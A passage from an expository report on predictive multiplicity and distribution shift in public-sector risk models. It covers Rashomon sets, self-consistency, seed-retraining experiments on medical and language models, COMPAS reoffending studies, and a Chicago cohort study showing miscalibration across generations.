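discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The symbol 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in where the maximum appears. Ambiguity can use a different model for each person whose prediction changes, so it is never smaller than discrepancy.

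An example from Marx and colleagues shows how large discrepancy and ambiguity can get. It has 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features. Everyone with exactly one of the features has the outcome, and nobody else does. A linear model, which adds up points and applies a threshold, can't represent this rule. The four best linear models each misclassify a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every person's prediction depends on which model is used, so the ambiguity is 100%.

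In this example the discrepancy is as large as it can be. When there are only two possible predictions, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about is therefore at most the sum of their error rates:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × L_S(h₀) + ε

The limit is 50% when the error is 25% and there is no margin, and 11% when the error is 5% and the margin is 1 percentage point.

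Both measures depend on how an analyst defines the competing models and searches for them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures to risk scores, found that results varied considerably depending on whether competing models had to match the best model's training loss, AUC or calibration error. Marx and colleagues found far less disagreement when they varied only the settings of a standard fitting method than when they searched all linear models. An agency that retrains its model a few times and finds little disagreement therefore can't conclude that little exists.

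Ambiguity also counts a person in full even if only one eccentric model out of thousands disagrees about him. Self-consistency gives a better idea of what usually happens. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it for a person x as the probability that two models from the same training process, trained on different samples of the same size, give the same prediction:

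SC(x) = P(h₁(x) = h₂(x))

To estimate it, they resample the training cases many times and train a model on each sample. If B₁ of the B models flag the person and B₀ don't, the estimate is

SC(x) = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If 100 models split 99 to 1 on a person, the chance that two of them picked at random agree is 98%. A split of 90 to 10 gives 82%, and an even split gives just under 50%, which is about the lowest possible value. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the extremes with two people from an American dataset on reoffending. All 100 models agreed about one person and split evenly on the other.

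This formula doesn't include the true outcome, so all 100 models can be wrong about someone and still have a self-consistency of 100%, as happens in a structural failure. High self-consistency means only that a person's prediction didn't depend on which cases happened to be in the training sample.

### A floor on average agreement

Singh and Castillo apply the same idea to any fixed set of K models. A person's self-consistency is then the share of all possible pairs of models that agree about him, and there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. They prove that its average over a dataset can't fall below a certain level, which depends only on K and on the models' average error L:

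average SC ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ = K × L is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ.

The proof works by counting the pairs of models that disagree. Suppose r of 10 models are wrong about a woman. Because only two predictions are possible, the r wrong models all agree with one another, and so do the 10 − r right ones. Each disagreeing pair therefore contains one wrong model and one right one, so there are r(10 − r) such pairs. That is 0 pairs if no model is wrong, 9 if one is, 16 if two are, 21 if three are, 24 if four are and 25 if five are.

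If the average error is 30%, an average of three of the 10 models are wrong about each person. When exactly three are wrong about everybody, 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about each person, so the average self-consistency is 24/45, or about 53%. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly like this, because each additional wrong model, up to five, adds fewer disagreeing pairs than the one before. If two models are wrong about half the people and four about the other half, an average of (16 + 24)/2 = 20 pairs disagree. If all 10 models are wrong about the same 30% of people, no pair disagrees and self-consistency is 100%.

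The δ term is needed when μ isn't a whole number. With an average error of 25%, μ is 2.5, and errors are spread most evenly when two models are wrong about each person in half the group and three about each person in the rest. The average number of disagreeing pairs is then (16 + 21)/2 = 18.5, so the floor is about 59%.

A floor of 53% is a weak guarantee, since ten models that split five to five over every person would have a self-consistency of 44%. Actual agreement can be much higher than the floor, and Singh and Castillo measured an average of 91% in Catalan prison data. An error rate of 30% is compatible with anything from near-total agreement to agreement close to that of coin tosses. The theorem therefore can't show that a tool's predictions are arbitrary, and an agency has to measure agreement separately.

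### Why records about people leave so much open

The minimum level of agreement depends heavily on the error rate. Ten models with an average error of 5% must agree at least 90% of the time. Few models of human behaviour are that accurate, partly because the outcomes they predict often depend on later events. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of whether somebody commits a crime within two years of leaving prison, which may depend on whether the person finds a job. They call this randomness in outcomes label noise, a term that also covers clerical errors in the recorded labels.

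Noise brings models' error rates closer together, so more models count as equally accurate. Suppose two models have errors of 10% and 12%. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the worse one is outside the Rashomon set. Now suppose that chance reverses 25% of outcomes, regardless of the person's features. The better model is then right about 75% of the people it previously got right and 25% of those it got wrong. That makes it right about 70% of people overall, so its error is 30%. By the same calculation, the worse model's error is 31%. The gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 1, which puts the worse model in the set.

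Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to measure. On a held-out test of 1,000 people, the standard error of a measured error rate is about 0.7 percentage points if the true rate is 5%, and about 1.4 if it is 30%. Semenova and colleagues prove that noise increases the variance of a model's errors, and argue that this widens the gap between training and test results. An analyst who notices this wider gap switches to a simpler type of model. Simpler types tend to have a larger Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models of that type that are nearly as good as the best. Semenova and colleagues observed this tendency in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

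That argument is mainly about why simple models often do as well as complicated ones. A larger share of a smaller class of models doesn't have to mean more disagreement about individuals. The evidence for more disagreement comes from experiments that kept the type of model fixed and randomly reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets. As noise increased, the number of decision trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. The average difference between the trees' predictions also rose for most datasets, though it stayed about the same in two, probably because those were already noisy.

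They also prove an upper limit on the average difference between the predictions of models in the set:

average difference ≤ 2(L + ε)(1 − (L + ε)) + 2ε

where L is the error of the best model. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the limit is about 13% if the best model is wrong about 5% of cases, and about 45% if it is wrong about 30%. Noise therefore makes room for disagreement. Semenova and colleagues have no matching lower limit, and they acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

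Having many good models can also be useful. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that when outcomes are noisy, simple and complicated models can belong to the same Rashomon set. An agency can then choose a simple model that its staff can understand, with little or no loss of accuracy on the old cases. That accuracy doesn't establish how well the model will do on new cases.

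### How a shift separates tied models

Two equally accurate models can start to differ in accuracy when the people they disagree about become more common. The court's two models disagreed about 20 of 10,000 old cases, so their error rates could differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Suppose judges then stop issuing warrants for first missed hearings, and 2,000 of the next 10,000 defendants have a missed hearing and no warrant, the combination on which the models disagree. The error rates could now differ by as much as 20 percentage points, although neither model has changed.

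The term ½d in the bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues measures this change in disagreement. For the court, it is at least 19.8 percentage points, because this pair's disagreement rises from 0.2% to 20%. In that theory, a shift is dangerous to the extent that it can turn a negligible disagreement between two models into a large one. If the old records had ruled out one of the models, its disagreement with the other wouldn't matter.

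D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants are so highly correlated that a score needs only one from each cluster, and the choice makes little difference to its accuracy. The researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the same clusters, with data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants but varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The correlation between a score's rank in one group and its rank in the other was only 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on the British group would have been of little use in finding one that did well on the other. The usual method of choosing variants gave slightly better results than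 random choice in the British group but no advantage in the non-British group.

Models can agree on every old case and still disagree on new ones. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied five computer-trained policies, meaning rules for choosing one action after another, that behaved identically when an agent had to complete five jobs. With six to ten jobs, they behaved differently and had different success rates. This was a simulated task far from any public service, but the same reasoning applies to the court's two models. If the missed-hearing and warrant columns had matched in all 10,000 old cases, the models would have shown zero ambiguity and zero discrepancy on those cases, but they would still have disagreed under the new warrant policy.

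How much the errors of equally accurate models can differ after a shift in the data depends on the shift. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple neural network and could construct a small shift, aimed at one trained copy, that roughly tripled that copy's error but barely affected another copy with the same held-out error. This proves that equal test scores don't imply equal robustness, but it may exaggerate the danger in practice, because real populations don't change in whatever direction would hurt a particular model most.

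*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves, however, that after a sufficiently small covariate shift, models close to the best remain close to the best, within a slightly wider margin. If only 40 of the court's next 10,000 defendants had a missed hearing and no warrant, the two models' error rates could differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. All the models could still get worse together. The theorem also concerns average error, so for any of those 40 defendants, one model would still order weekly check-ins and the other would not.

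An agency can measure how often two models disagree before it knows any outcomes, but it needs outcomes to measure their error. If the court ran both models on new defendants, it would see their disagreement jump from 0.2% to 20% as soon as the new warrant policy took effect, months before enough hearings had taken place to show which model was wrong. Comparing the models would not reveal the errors caused by the text messages, because the messages make both models wrong in the same way.

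## Experiments that retrain the same model many times

Many training programs use a random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so if a defendant's risk score depends on it, part of the score is not based on evidence. Researchers can check how often this happens by training the same model many times with different seeds.

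D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with different seeds, checked that the copies were about equally accurate on the held-out test, and then compared them on stress tests. The copies share the same features, past cases and programmer, so the design separates the effect of the seed, an arbitrary choice, from almost everything else that could make two models differ. A few seeds produce only some of the equally accurate models, so the comparison probably understates how much such models can disagree.

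### Three kinds of stress test

The examples in the third column come from D'Amour and colleagues, and the fourth applies the same idea to the imaginary court.

| Stress test | What the analyst does | Example | In the court | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Measures accuracy separately in each subgroup | Accuracy of a skin-condition model by skin type | Error rates for defendants under and over 25 | Yes |
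| Shifted | Measures accuracy on a changed population or changed inputs | Eye images from a type of camera absent from training | Cases from another county | Yes |
| Contrastive | Changes one detail of a case and compares the predictions | "A man is walking" becomes "a woman is walking" | A warrant added to a record with a missed hearing | No |

An agency can run a contrastive test before deploying a model, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But somebody has to decide whether the prediction should change. It clearly shouldn't if the analyst alters only the spelling of a street name. If she adds a warrant, the answer depends on why people miss hearings, which nobody could determine from the court's old records.

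Stratified tests are harder to interpret when groups are small, because accuracy in a small group varies a good deal by chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of the skin-condition model and found that accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation in the resulting random groups. For one skin type with 437 images, 29% of shuffles produced at least as much variation as the real group. For another with 798 images, only 3% did. They rightly describe the finding as exploratory. They ran this check on four skin types, and if the checks were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time.

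### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

The experiment closest to a public decision uses US Department of Veterans Affairs records for 703,782 patients from 2011 to 2015. Every six hours, the model predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Missed warnings matter because early treatment can improve outcomes.

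Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a blood test for creatinine. Most patients have this test routinely in the early morning, while those who need closer watching may have extra tests later in the day. In the test data, the overall rate of kidney injury stayed between 2.2% and 2.4% at all hours. Among patients who had just had a creatinine test, however, it was 6.2% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9.2% between 6 p.m. and midnight. The time of a test therefore partly indicates how worried the staff were. Like the warrants in the court's database, it reflects what an institution did, and it could stop indicating concern if the hospital rearranged its ward rounds.

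D'Amour and colleagues tested whether equally accurate models relied on this signal to the same extent. They trained 15 neural networks, using five seeds for each of three network types (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM). In one stress test, they moved each patient's records to a different time of day. In a harsher one, they also deleted the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

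They scored the networks with a measure that is higher when a network catches more injuries and raises fewer false alarms. Scores for the hours from midnight to 6 a.m. were about 35 on the held-out test. The table gives the gap between the best and worst network in each group for those hours.

| Networks compared | Held-out test | Times moved | Times moved and blood tests deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
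| All 15 | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| Five LSTM seeds | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Five UGRNN seeds | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Five SRU seeds | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The gap among all 15 networks widens under stress in all four parts of the day. But much of the gap comes from the type of network, because the LSTMs do better than the others throughout. When only the seed varies, the gap widens for two types and narrows for the third. The whole-day figures also fit poorly with the claim that stress spreads the results out, because the held-out range that D'Amour and colleagues give, 34.59 to 36.61, is wider than the range under either stress test. Average performance alone would be fairly weak evidence for the claim.

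The evidence from individual decisions is much stronger. Two LSTMs with nearly identical scores, which differed only in their seed, often changed different decisions when patients' early-morning records were moved to the afternoon and the blood tests were deleted. One network withdrew 1,400 warnings and the other 1,206, but only 423 of these were the same. One issued 394 new warnings and the other 764, with 103 in common.

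If the counts cover all 332,743 early-morning creatinine readings in the test data, each network changed its decision on just over half a percent of them. Most readings presumably triggered no warning, so the share of warnings affected must be larger, but it can't be calculated because the paper doesn't give the total number of warnings.

Not every changed decision was a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the deleted blood tests contained real information about patients' health. A sensible doctor might also change her mind after losing half the test results. But the experiment does establish that the choice of seed affected which patients lost their warnings.

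The researchers also trained a network without the time of day, and it scored 36.8, slightly above the best of the original 15. So the networks hadn't needed that column to do well on the held-out test. But deleting it may not have removed the information it carried. When the researchers added a component to predict the time of day from what the network had learned, it was right in 85% of cases, because the time could be inferred from other features.

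An experiment with eye images gives a cleaner result because only the seed varied. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye damage from diabetes and tested them on images from a type of camera not used for the training images. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the held-out test. Some extra variation was expected, because there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the held-out test. But a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size still found the extra variation unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. If a clinic bought a new type of camera, its risk percentages could become wrong by an amount that depended on which copy it had.

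### Records of reoffending

Much of the evidence on criminal justice comes from one dataset, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. It contains records of people in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The experiments below train new models on these records, so they don't test COMPAS itself.

Marx and colleagues searched for competing models directly instead of trying different seeds. They first found the linear model with the lowest error on the training cases. Then, for each person, they looked for the most accurate linear model that gave that person the opposite prediction. If that model's error was within 1 percentage point of the best model's, they counted the person as affected by the choice of model. This method calculates the exact share of people affected, which is called the ambiguity.

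In a dataset of 5,380 COMPAS records, the best model for predicting rearrest was wrong on 33.4% of test cases. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people, and replacing the best model with a single competing model could change 17% of predictions. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, the share of people affected ranged from 4% to 53%.

The 44% includes people whose prediction would change only under a model that an agency would be unlikely to end up with. Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 models with a standard statistical package, changing only the settings that control how strongly it penalises large weights. Among these models, the prediction depended on which model was chosen for 10% of people, and a single replacement changed at most 7% of predictions. These lower figures are probably a better guide to what happens when an analyst tries a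 few reasonable settings, but the higher ones matter more to a defendant who wants to know whether the records require the prediction he got.

Applying a second reasonable criterion, such as fairness, can still leave many models to choose from. Marx and colleagues looked among the competing models for the one with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, and found 102 that were within 1 percentage point of the best on that measure.

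*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* examines risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, and counts a person only if their score changes by at least a chosen amount. With a 1% margin in training loss and a required change of 20 percentage points, a single replacement model could change the scores of up to 5.4% of people in the COMPAS data. The figures for two medical datasets were 3.6% and 1.2%. Large changes in score are less common than changed yes-or-no predictions, since a prediction can change when someone's risk moves only from 49% to 51%.

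Cooper and colleagues' experiment is closer to what happens when an agency retrains its model on slightly different cases. They drew 101 random samples from the COMPAS training data, allowing repeats within each sample, and trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on each. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 70%, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about them. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were split almost evenly.

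These numbers are high partly because of the design. A sample drawn with repeats leaves out more than a third of the original cases on average, so each forest learned from fewer distinct cases than an agency's own model would. The researchers also didn't exclude the less accurate forests. The experiment measures how much predictions depend on who happened to be in the training data, which overlaps with underspecification but also includes the ordinary uncertainty of a limited sample. Both matter to a court that retrains its model every year on new defendants.

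The results also vary with the dataset. On an older census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, most people had a self-consistency above 90%. The forests were wrong about only 17% of people, so their predictions could vary less than those of rearrest models usually can. Singh and Castillo's average of 91% in Catalan prison data is another reason not to treat COMPAS as typical.

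Studies disagree on whether the choice of model affects some groups more than others. When Marx and colleagues predicted violent rearrest from COMPAS records, it affected 73% of African Americans and 37% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, which predicts rearrest for any crime, reports 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Cooper and colleagues found practically the same self-consistency for white and non-white people. The outcomes, models and measures all differ, so these studies don't establish that one group generally bears more of the arbitrariness.

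An audit of a single trained model can go wrong for the same reason. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, individual models had very different error rates for different groups. But the false positive rate averaged over many logistic regressions on COMPAS was 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across ten ways of splitting the data. Cooper and colleagues point out that much of the published research reports far larger gaps, often from a handful of models. An agency that audits one model and finds a gap of 6 points should check whether retrained copies have the same gap before it draws conclusions about the training data.

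### How close counts as equally good

All of these results depend on which models count as equally accurate. A wider accuracy margin admits more models, so it can only increase the disagreement. Marx and colleagues suggest choosing a margin wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in use. This is sensible, but it implies that the margin should depend on the amount of data.

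For the 5,380 COMPAS records, a tolerance of 1 percentage point in error rate is easy to defend. The test set contained a fifth of the records, about 1,076. The best model and its most different competitor disagreed on 15.1% of these, or about 162 cases. Their error rates were 33.4% and 34.5%, so the best model was right in about 87 of those cases and the competitor in about 75. Tossing a fair coin 162 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so an agency would have little basis for saying that one model was better.

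The largest of the eight datasets has 114,522 records from California, and its test set has about 22,900. Suppose two models disagree about 15% of them and their error rates differ by 1 point. One model would then be right in about 1,832 of the disputed cases and the other in about 1,603. Chance would produce so large a difference only about once in 10,000 tries. The records do contain a reason to prefer one of these models, and counting them as tied exaggerates the arbitrariness. (Both sums treat every record as a separate person, although Marx and colleagues duplicated some records to balance the outcomes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the sums suggest.)

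Balancing also means that half the records in each dataset have the outcome, whereas violent rearrest, for example, is much rarer among real defendants. Marx and colleagues found that balancing made almost no difference to their measures. But an agency with a threshold of 10% or 80% would have different people near the threshold, and predictions change most easily for people near it.

The choice of data limits the conclusions, whatever margin is used. COMPAS covers one county, and four of the eight datasets describe people who left prison in 1994. The models trained on those four used about 20 simple features. An agency with richer records might predict better, which would leave less room for disagreement between models, or its extra columns might duplicate one another and allow more. Experiments on public benchmark data can show that the problem is possible with records like these, but an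 agency has to retrain on its own records to measure how much its own models disagree.

### Changing analysts' choices instead of seeds

Programmers make many decisions that look technical, such as whether to group ages into bands. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) studies these decisions using a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which the researcher lists the reasonable options for every decision and runs all the combinations.

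In their example, a model predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine decisions, including which features to leave out, how to group age and income, which type of model to train and what cutoff to use. This gave 61,440 combinations. For each one they calculated the equalised odds difference, a fairness measure based on two rates. The first is the share of people with public insurance whom the model identifies correctly, and the second is the share of people without it whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. The measure is the largest gap between any two racial groups on either rate, and ranges from 0 (no gap) to 1.

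The results covered the full range from 0 to 1. But accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%, so many of these models were not equally good, and underspecification does not explain the whole spread. Much of the difference in accuracy came from the cutoff. An office that can help 10% of people and one that can help 25% use different cutoffs because their budgets differ, which is not an arbitrary choice. The better evidence of underspecification is that fairness still varied widely among models with similar overall performance, and that the correlation between accuracy and the fairness measure was only 0.19.

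The most influential decision, which few officials would think to ask about, was how to divide the records into training and test cases. Programmers can divide them at random or make sure that both sets have the same proportion of insured people, the same racial mix, or both. This decision accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness measure, and its interaction with the cutoff accounted for another 31.3%.

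Small groups probably explain part of this. The smallest of the nine racial categories made up 0.01% of the data, so a test set of 20,000 people would include about two of its members. If only one had insurance, the share of the group's insured members identified correctly would be either 0% or 100%, and that one person could move the fairness measure from near 0 to near 1. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five seeds and got very similar results, so the pattern doesn't come from one unlucky split. But a measure based on the largest gap among nine groups will be large in many splits if some groups are tiny.

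Simson and colleagues' other analysis shows the same difficulty more clearly because it doesn't change the model. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, for example by including only people in San Francisco, leaving out non-citizens, or merging all the minority groups into one. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst fairness results differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 on the original evaluation and 0, a perfect score, on another. Merging the groups can hide a serious problem in one of them, while keeping them separate can produce an alarming result based on only two or three people. Simson and colleagues worry that a dishonest vendor could pick whichever evaluation looks best. An agency can make this harder by choosing the evaluation before anyone sees the results.

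Employment offices face similar choices. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), a German case study, describes statistical profiling as an alternative to fixed rules or a caseworker's judgement. The office trains a model on past labour market records to predict who will be out of work for more than a year, and uses the predictions to decide whom to support early. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, examine how choices made in building such models affect the results. The same four researchers report in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) that profiling models that perform well on average can be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups, and that the rule for turning scores into decisions can greatly change how fair the outcome is.

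The rule for choosing whom to help matters even if every score stays the same. Suppose one office supports the 10% of job seekers with the highest risk. Another supports people in the middle because it thinks its short courses won't be enough for those at highest risk. A man with a very high score would get help only from the first office. Unlike the choice of a random seed, this rule is a policy that officials can explain and voters can object to, provided someone recognizes it as a policy and doesn't leave it to the programmer.

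### Repeating the test on language models

Language models are harder to test this way because training one from scratch is expensive. D'Amour and colleagues ran the test on BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights. They trained five copies on the same text with different seeds. They then adapted each copy to each task 20 times, again changing only the seed, which gave 100 models per task.

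One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between the gap in these ratings and the actual share of women in each job was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. A model's accuracy on the main task did little to predict how much it relied on gender.

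On another task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, models adapted from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble one another. This matters to any public agency that buys a language model, because the supplier has already done the initial training. The agency could adapt the model 20 times and find that all 20 versions agree, but they could still share a stereotype that came from the seed the supplier chose. Far larger models have since replaced BERT, so the exact correlations may not apply to them, but agencies still usually depend on a supplier's single training run.

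Many agencies would give a general-purpose model written instructions rather than train their own, and they could repeat the experiment by rewording those instructions. Suppose a council asks a model whether each child protection referral needs a home visit. One official writes "Does this family need a visit?" and another writes "Should a social worker visit this family?" If each wording matches the council's final decision in 85% of 1,000 old referrals, each differs from that decision in 150, so the two could give the same answer on every referral or different answers on as many as 300. The wording then acts much like a random seed, because the held-out test gives no reason to choose between the two versions.

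Running the same language model repeatedly is a less exact parallel to retraining. Once an agency has chosen its model, a trained risk score gives the same result whenever a clerk enters the same record. But a language model may choose its words partly at random, so two families in the same situation could get different decisions from the same system. If it answers yes to a given record 70% of the time, two separate runs agree only 58% of the time. The council can measure how often runs agree without knowing which answer is right.

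When a supplier replaces its model with a new version, decisions may change even if the council's instructions stay the same. But the new version may have different training text, a different size and new safety rules, so a change in its answers can't be attributed to underspecification alone. The council can still run the old referrals through both versions and count the changed answers. If the two versions are about equally accurate but give different answers for 80 families, the decisions for those families depend on when the supplier released its update.

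Comparing retrained versions of a model is difficult when the model writes free text. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that open-ended answers have no settled standard of correctness. The developer of an ordinary risk model defines success in advance, such as predicting rearrest, and can then count the errors. But a summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is accurate. If Relins and Birks are right, an analyst can't confirm that two versions are equally good, so she can't tell whether a difference between them is arbitrary or reflects quality.

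Their paper is an argument about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it reports no experiment of this kind. It is persuasive about summaries and analysis but less so about yes-or-no questions such as the council's, where an agency can compare the answers with past decisions or later events, though those records have faults too. For free text, the council could still generate ten summaries of the same statement and compare them, but a person would have to read all ten to notice that one leaves out, for example, that the witness wasn't wearing her glasses.

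## Studies that train on one population and test on another

Researchers can train a model on one group of people and test it on another whose outcomes are already known. The drop in performance directly measures how much the shift harms that model, and researchers don't have to wait years for the outcomes. Experiments that change only the random seed can't measure this harm because they keep the population fixed.

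### Two generations in Chicago

The study that most closely resembles a court's use of risk scores comes from Chicago. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, used a survey that began in the mid-1990s with children from a representative sample of the city's neighbourhoods. Their data covered 1,057 people, some born between 1979 and 1988 and the rest in the mid-1990s. They trained models on the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, and then tested the models on the younger group. They identified arrests from Illinois criminal records up to 2020.

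An agency could hardly have narrowed the gap between the groups at the time, though it may look unfairly wide. The youngest people in the older group turned 24 in 2012, about when the younger group turned 17. An agency could have dropped the people born around 1979, but it could not have found complete outcomes for anyone born much after 1988.

One of the models used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35 features, including family income and neighbourhood crime. The researchers fitted it with lasso logistic regression, which shrinks the weights so that the model fits less of the noise in its training cases.

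| | Six risk factors | 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Average overprediction, younger group | 89% | 56% |

The calibration slope comes from fitting a straight line through zero:

actual risk = slope × predicted risk

A slope of 1 means that predictions match outcomes on average. With a slope of 0.53, people with a predicted risk of 40% have an actual risk of about 21%, so the prediction is 89% too high (1/0.53 = 1.89). With a slope of 0.64, it is 56% too high (1/0.64 = 1.56). Each slope summarizes all the scores, so the error at any particular score could be larger or smaller.

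The fall in AUC from 0.730 to 0.712 is much weaker evidence, because chance could easily explain it. In a group of 500 people, 100 of whom have the outcome, an AUC of about 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03. The younger group was one of four age groups that together made up the 1,057, so it probably had fewer than 500 people and a larger standard error. An agency that watched only the AUC would have seen little wrong with the larger model even though its scores were more than 50% too high, much as the imaginary court would have missed the effect of its text messages.

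Montana and colleagues checked several other explanations. The six-factor model overpredicted in all three racial groups (Black, Latino, and white or other), with slopes between 0.45 and 0.60, so a change in the city's racial mix can't be the cause. The results barely changed when they left out drug arrests, where police have a lot of discretion, or when they added census data about the neighbourhoods where people grew up.

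Real court tools rely heavily on criminal history, which these models left out. When the researchers added whether the person was arrested at age 17 or 18, and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but the models still overpredicted by 67% and 35%. Two versions with longer arrest histories gave similar results. The sample represents young people in general, however, and defendants might have changed less or more. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people with arrest or conviction records.

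The major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s. An earlier analysis of the same survey, cited by Montana and colleagues, attributed the differences between generations in roughly equal parts to changes in crime and changes in policing. The label was arrest, so a young man's risk could fall because he behaved better than his predecessors or because the police had stopped looking for what he did. Three of the same researchers had already warned, in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, that models trained on earlier generations might be poorly calibrated for later ones. Many of the falls in arrests have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on years with few arrests could underpredict for the next generation rather than overpredict.

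Overprediction also matters to agencies that want to help people. Suppose a city offers mentoring to 100 teenagers with a predicted 40% risk of arrest, and mentoring prevents a quarter of arrests. The city expects to prevent 10 arrests. If the true risk is 21%, it will prevent about 5, so each prevented arrest will cost about twice as much as planned. Montana and colleagues raise the same doubt about the Perry preschool programme, whose estimated benefits were more than seven times its costs. Its children were born around 1960, just before a long rise in crime, and the ratio may not hold for children born before a fall in crime.

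### Why lowering every score would not be enough

If a model predicts too much risk for everybody, the obvious repair is to lower all its scores. In logistic regression an analyst can do this by changing the intercept, a, which is the part of the formula that is the same for everyone:

log odds of arrest = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

The x's are a person's features and the b's are the weights on those features. Lowering the intercept, a, multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The correction for a base-rate shift has the same form.

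Montana and colleagues fitted the six-factor model separately to each generation. The intercept was −0.770 for the older group and −1.696 for the younger. As a rough guide, lowering the intercept by that difference multiplies the odds by e^(−0.926), or about 0.40, which turns a score of 40% into one of 21%. That would remove much of the average error if the weights were the same for both groups, but some of them differed greatly.

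| Feature | Weight, older group | Weight, younger group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.841 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.074 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.097 | 0.453 | 0.002 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |

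If two teenagers from the younger group are alike except that one has a first-generation immigrant mother, the model trained on the older group gives him the lower risk, while the model trained on the younger group gives him the higher risk. Changing the intercept of the model trained on the older group lowers both scores but doesn't change anyone's rank, so he still scores below the other teenager and the AUC stays the same. The Chicago data therefore contain a concept shift that a base-rate correction can't undo.

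The instability is fairly well established. The researchers compared ten weights, and if none had really changed, about one such study in ten would find at least one p-value below 0.01. This study found three, though two of them concern caregivers' marital status and are not independent. It is less certain which weights changed, because different ones shifted when the researchers altered the set of features, so this table is not a sound basis for a theory about immigrant families.

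Montana and colleagues suggest more frequent updating, among other remedies, and point out that New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it. Frequent updating is clearly better than that, but each update must still wait for outcomes to be observed. Sampson, one of the researchers, wrote about the result in 2026 in Vital City, a New York policy journal, and again attributed it to changes in crime and in the links between risk factors and arrest.

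### Who is in the top quarter

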